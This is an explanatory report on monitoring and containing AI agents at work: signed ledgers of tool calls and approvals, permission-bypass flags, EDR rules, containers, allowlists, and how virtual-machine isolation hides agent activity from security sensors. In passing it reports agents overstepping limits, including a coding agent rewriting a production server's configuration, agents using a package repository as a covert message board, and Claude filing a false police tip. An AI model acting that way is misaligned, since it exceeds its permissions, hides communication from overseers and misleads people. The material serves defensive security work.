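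An entry in the ledger can prove that the agent contacted a file-conversion service at 10:42 and that the company's rules allowed it, but not that the employee wanted the file sent there. Proving that also requires a record of the employee's decision.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that can record both an agent's tool calls and the approvals it receives. They propose that the agent's provider set money aside and pay the user if the agent breaks a specific promise, such as never sending an email without permission. The system signs a running record of the tool calls and sends the signatures to the user, so the provider can't change the record later without being noticed. It also stores each approval with the exact action it covers, so approval to send one email to Alice doesn't extend to another recipient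 or a changed message.

The researchers tested the checks on three collections of agent runs. The checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the missed violations depended on facts that appeared only in ordinary conversation, where a program could not reliably check them. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record authorisations and other relevant facts in a fixed format, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. False positives rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

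This system assumes that the software around the agent records its actions faithfully. Airlock is designed for cases where the agent has taken over that software, but its ledger contains no employee approvals. A company that wanted strong evidence of both what the agent did and what the employee permitted would need to combine parts of the two systems. Even then, an approval shows only that the employee agreed to what was on the screen. An employee may approve the upload of a spreadsheet without noticing that one account number in it is wrong.

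### Permission-bypass flags

Analysts can often tell whether an agent had to ask for approval. In the Mac tunnel case, Elastic found permission-bypass flags in the telemetry for the Claude Code session. An EDR rule can search commands for such a flag just as it searches for a web address after certutil. A match shows how the agent was configured, and the analyst doesn't have to guess what anyone intended.

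The flag removes the approval step but gives the agent no new rights. An agent running under the employee's account can open the same files either way. Without that step, the employee loses the chance to stop an upload to an unfamiliar address, and the analyst has no record of a person approving it.

Developers turn these modes on for speed, according to Elastic. An agent that acts every two seconds would otherwise keep stopping to ask for approval, and its user would have to stay at the desk to answer. The flag is therefore weak evidence of hostility, although the Nx malware used it too. Intezer treats the flag as an exposure rather than an attack, which seems right. The analyst can say for certain whether the flag was present and whether company policy allowed it.

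An administrator can configure EDR to block any agent that starts with the flag. This won't catch a user who skips approvals through a menu or a settings file, so it's better to disable the mode centrally if the agent's vendor offers a way to do so. A blanket ban may also annoy developers enough that they look for another agent. A company could instead allow the mode only inside a container. MXC keeps its rules out of the agent's control, so turning off the prompts there does not extend what the agent can reach.

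### An impostor, a hijacked agent and a misbehaving agent

The next table shows whether the remedies help with a hijacked agent, a misbehaving agent and an impostor (malware on the employee's laptop that uses the agent's name).

| Remedy | Impostor | Hijacked agent | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Exposed if it runs under the employee's account, but not if it gets into the agent's | Still under the right account, but with fewer files within reach | The log shows that the agent acted, so the employee doesn't get the blame |
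| Separate credentials | Refused by the finance website, unless it steals a working login | Can do only what its own login allows | Can submit a claim but not approve it |
| Container or virtual machine | Unaffected if it runs outside | Cannot reach the employee's saved passwords unless it escapes | Cannot change files that it may only read |
| Permitted list | Unaffected unless the list covers the whole computer | Cannot reach a stranger's website | Cannot reach an unapproved conversion service |

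Separate identities help most against a program that impersonates a legitimate agent, because using a familiar name is no longer enough to be trusted. Airlock could extend this check to outside services. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a booking website that verifies that a request comes from an agent confined by known rules. The check would reject a program that merely claimed to be such an agent, but it would accept a real one that had been hijacked.

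Containers and allowlists limit an agent's actions regardless of what prompted them. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that is asked to update a website and decides that the fastest way is to change the production server's configuration. If the container lets the agent read that configuration but not write to it, the change fails, as it would if a malicious web page had suggested it. Someone would still have to read the transcript to find out where the idea came from.

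The refusal is still useful evidence. If the expense-report agent may contact only the finance website, any attempt to reach another address clearly breaks its rules, and investigators can see this without a behavioural baseline. The attempt may have a harmless explanation, but a phone call to the finance department can often settle that. For a general assistant, a list of allowed addresses would either be so long that it blocked very little or cause constant refusals.

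### What isolation hides from security software

EDR sensors should still be able to record an agent that runs under a second Windows account, because both accounts share one operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a sensor outside it may record only one large program using the disk and the network, and miss the shells and scripts running inside. Alerts about stolen browser logins or new startup programs would then never fire.

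Airlock deliberately hides even more, because its design does not trust the computer's main operating system. That system cannot read the traffic between the two virtual machines. In the prototype, the supervisor's machine also controls the network card directly, so a sensor on the main system would probably miss the agent's connections. The ledger partly compensates by recording files and destinations, but it does not list the programs and commands that ran in the agent's machine.

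A company could install a second sensor inside the virtual machine, although an agent that took over the machine might be able to disable it. Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, in which the agent works on a separate cloud PC that the company manages through Intune. The company would have to collect telemetry from the cloud PC, because the employee's laptop would record little of the agent's activity. An unapproved virtual machine on a laptop should trigger an alert by itself, because an intruder's agent would be just as hard to observe inside one.

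### Harm through a permitted operation

OpenAI's agents had permission to use a package repository, and they used it as a message board. A list of allowed destinations would not have stopped them, because the repository had to be on the list. Such a list also would not stop a hijacked agent from uploading receipts to a stranger's account on the company's usual file-sharing service.

Limits on operations can be more precise. OpenShell's supervisor can check the type of web request as well as its destination. A rule that let Claude read public web pages but not submit forms would probably have blocked its false tip to the Philadelphia police. But it would also block the expense report, which the agent has to file through a form.

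The finance website itself could enforce a narrower rule by accepting reports from the agent's own login but refusing any bank account number that differs from the one on file. This would stop the altered spreadsheet, whether an outsider or the agent changed it. It would not stop a forged receipt for a dinner that never took place, because the agent's job is to claim every receipt in the folder.
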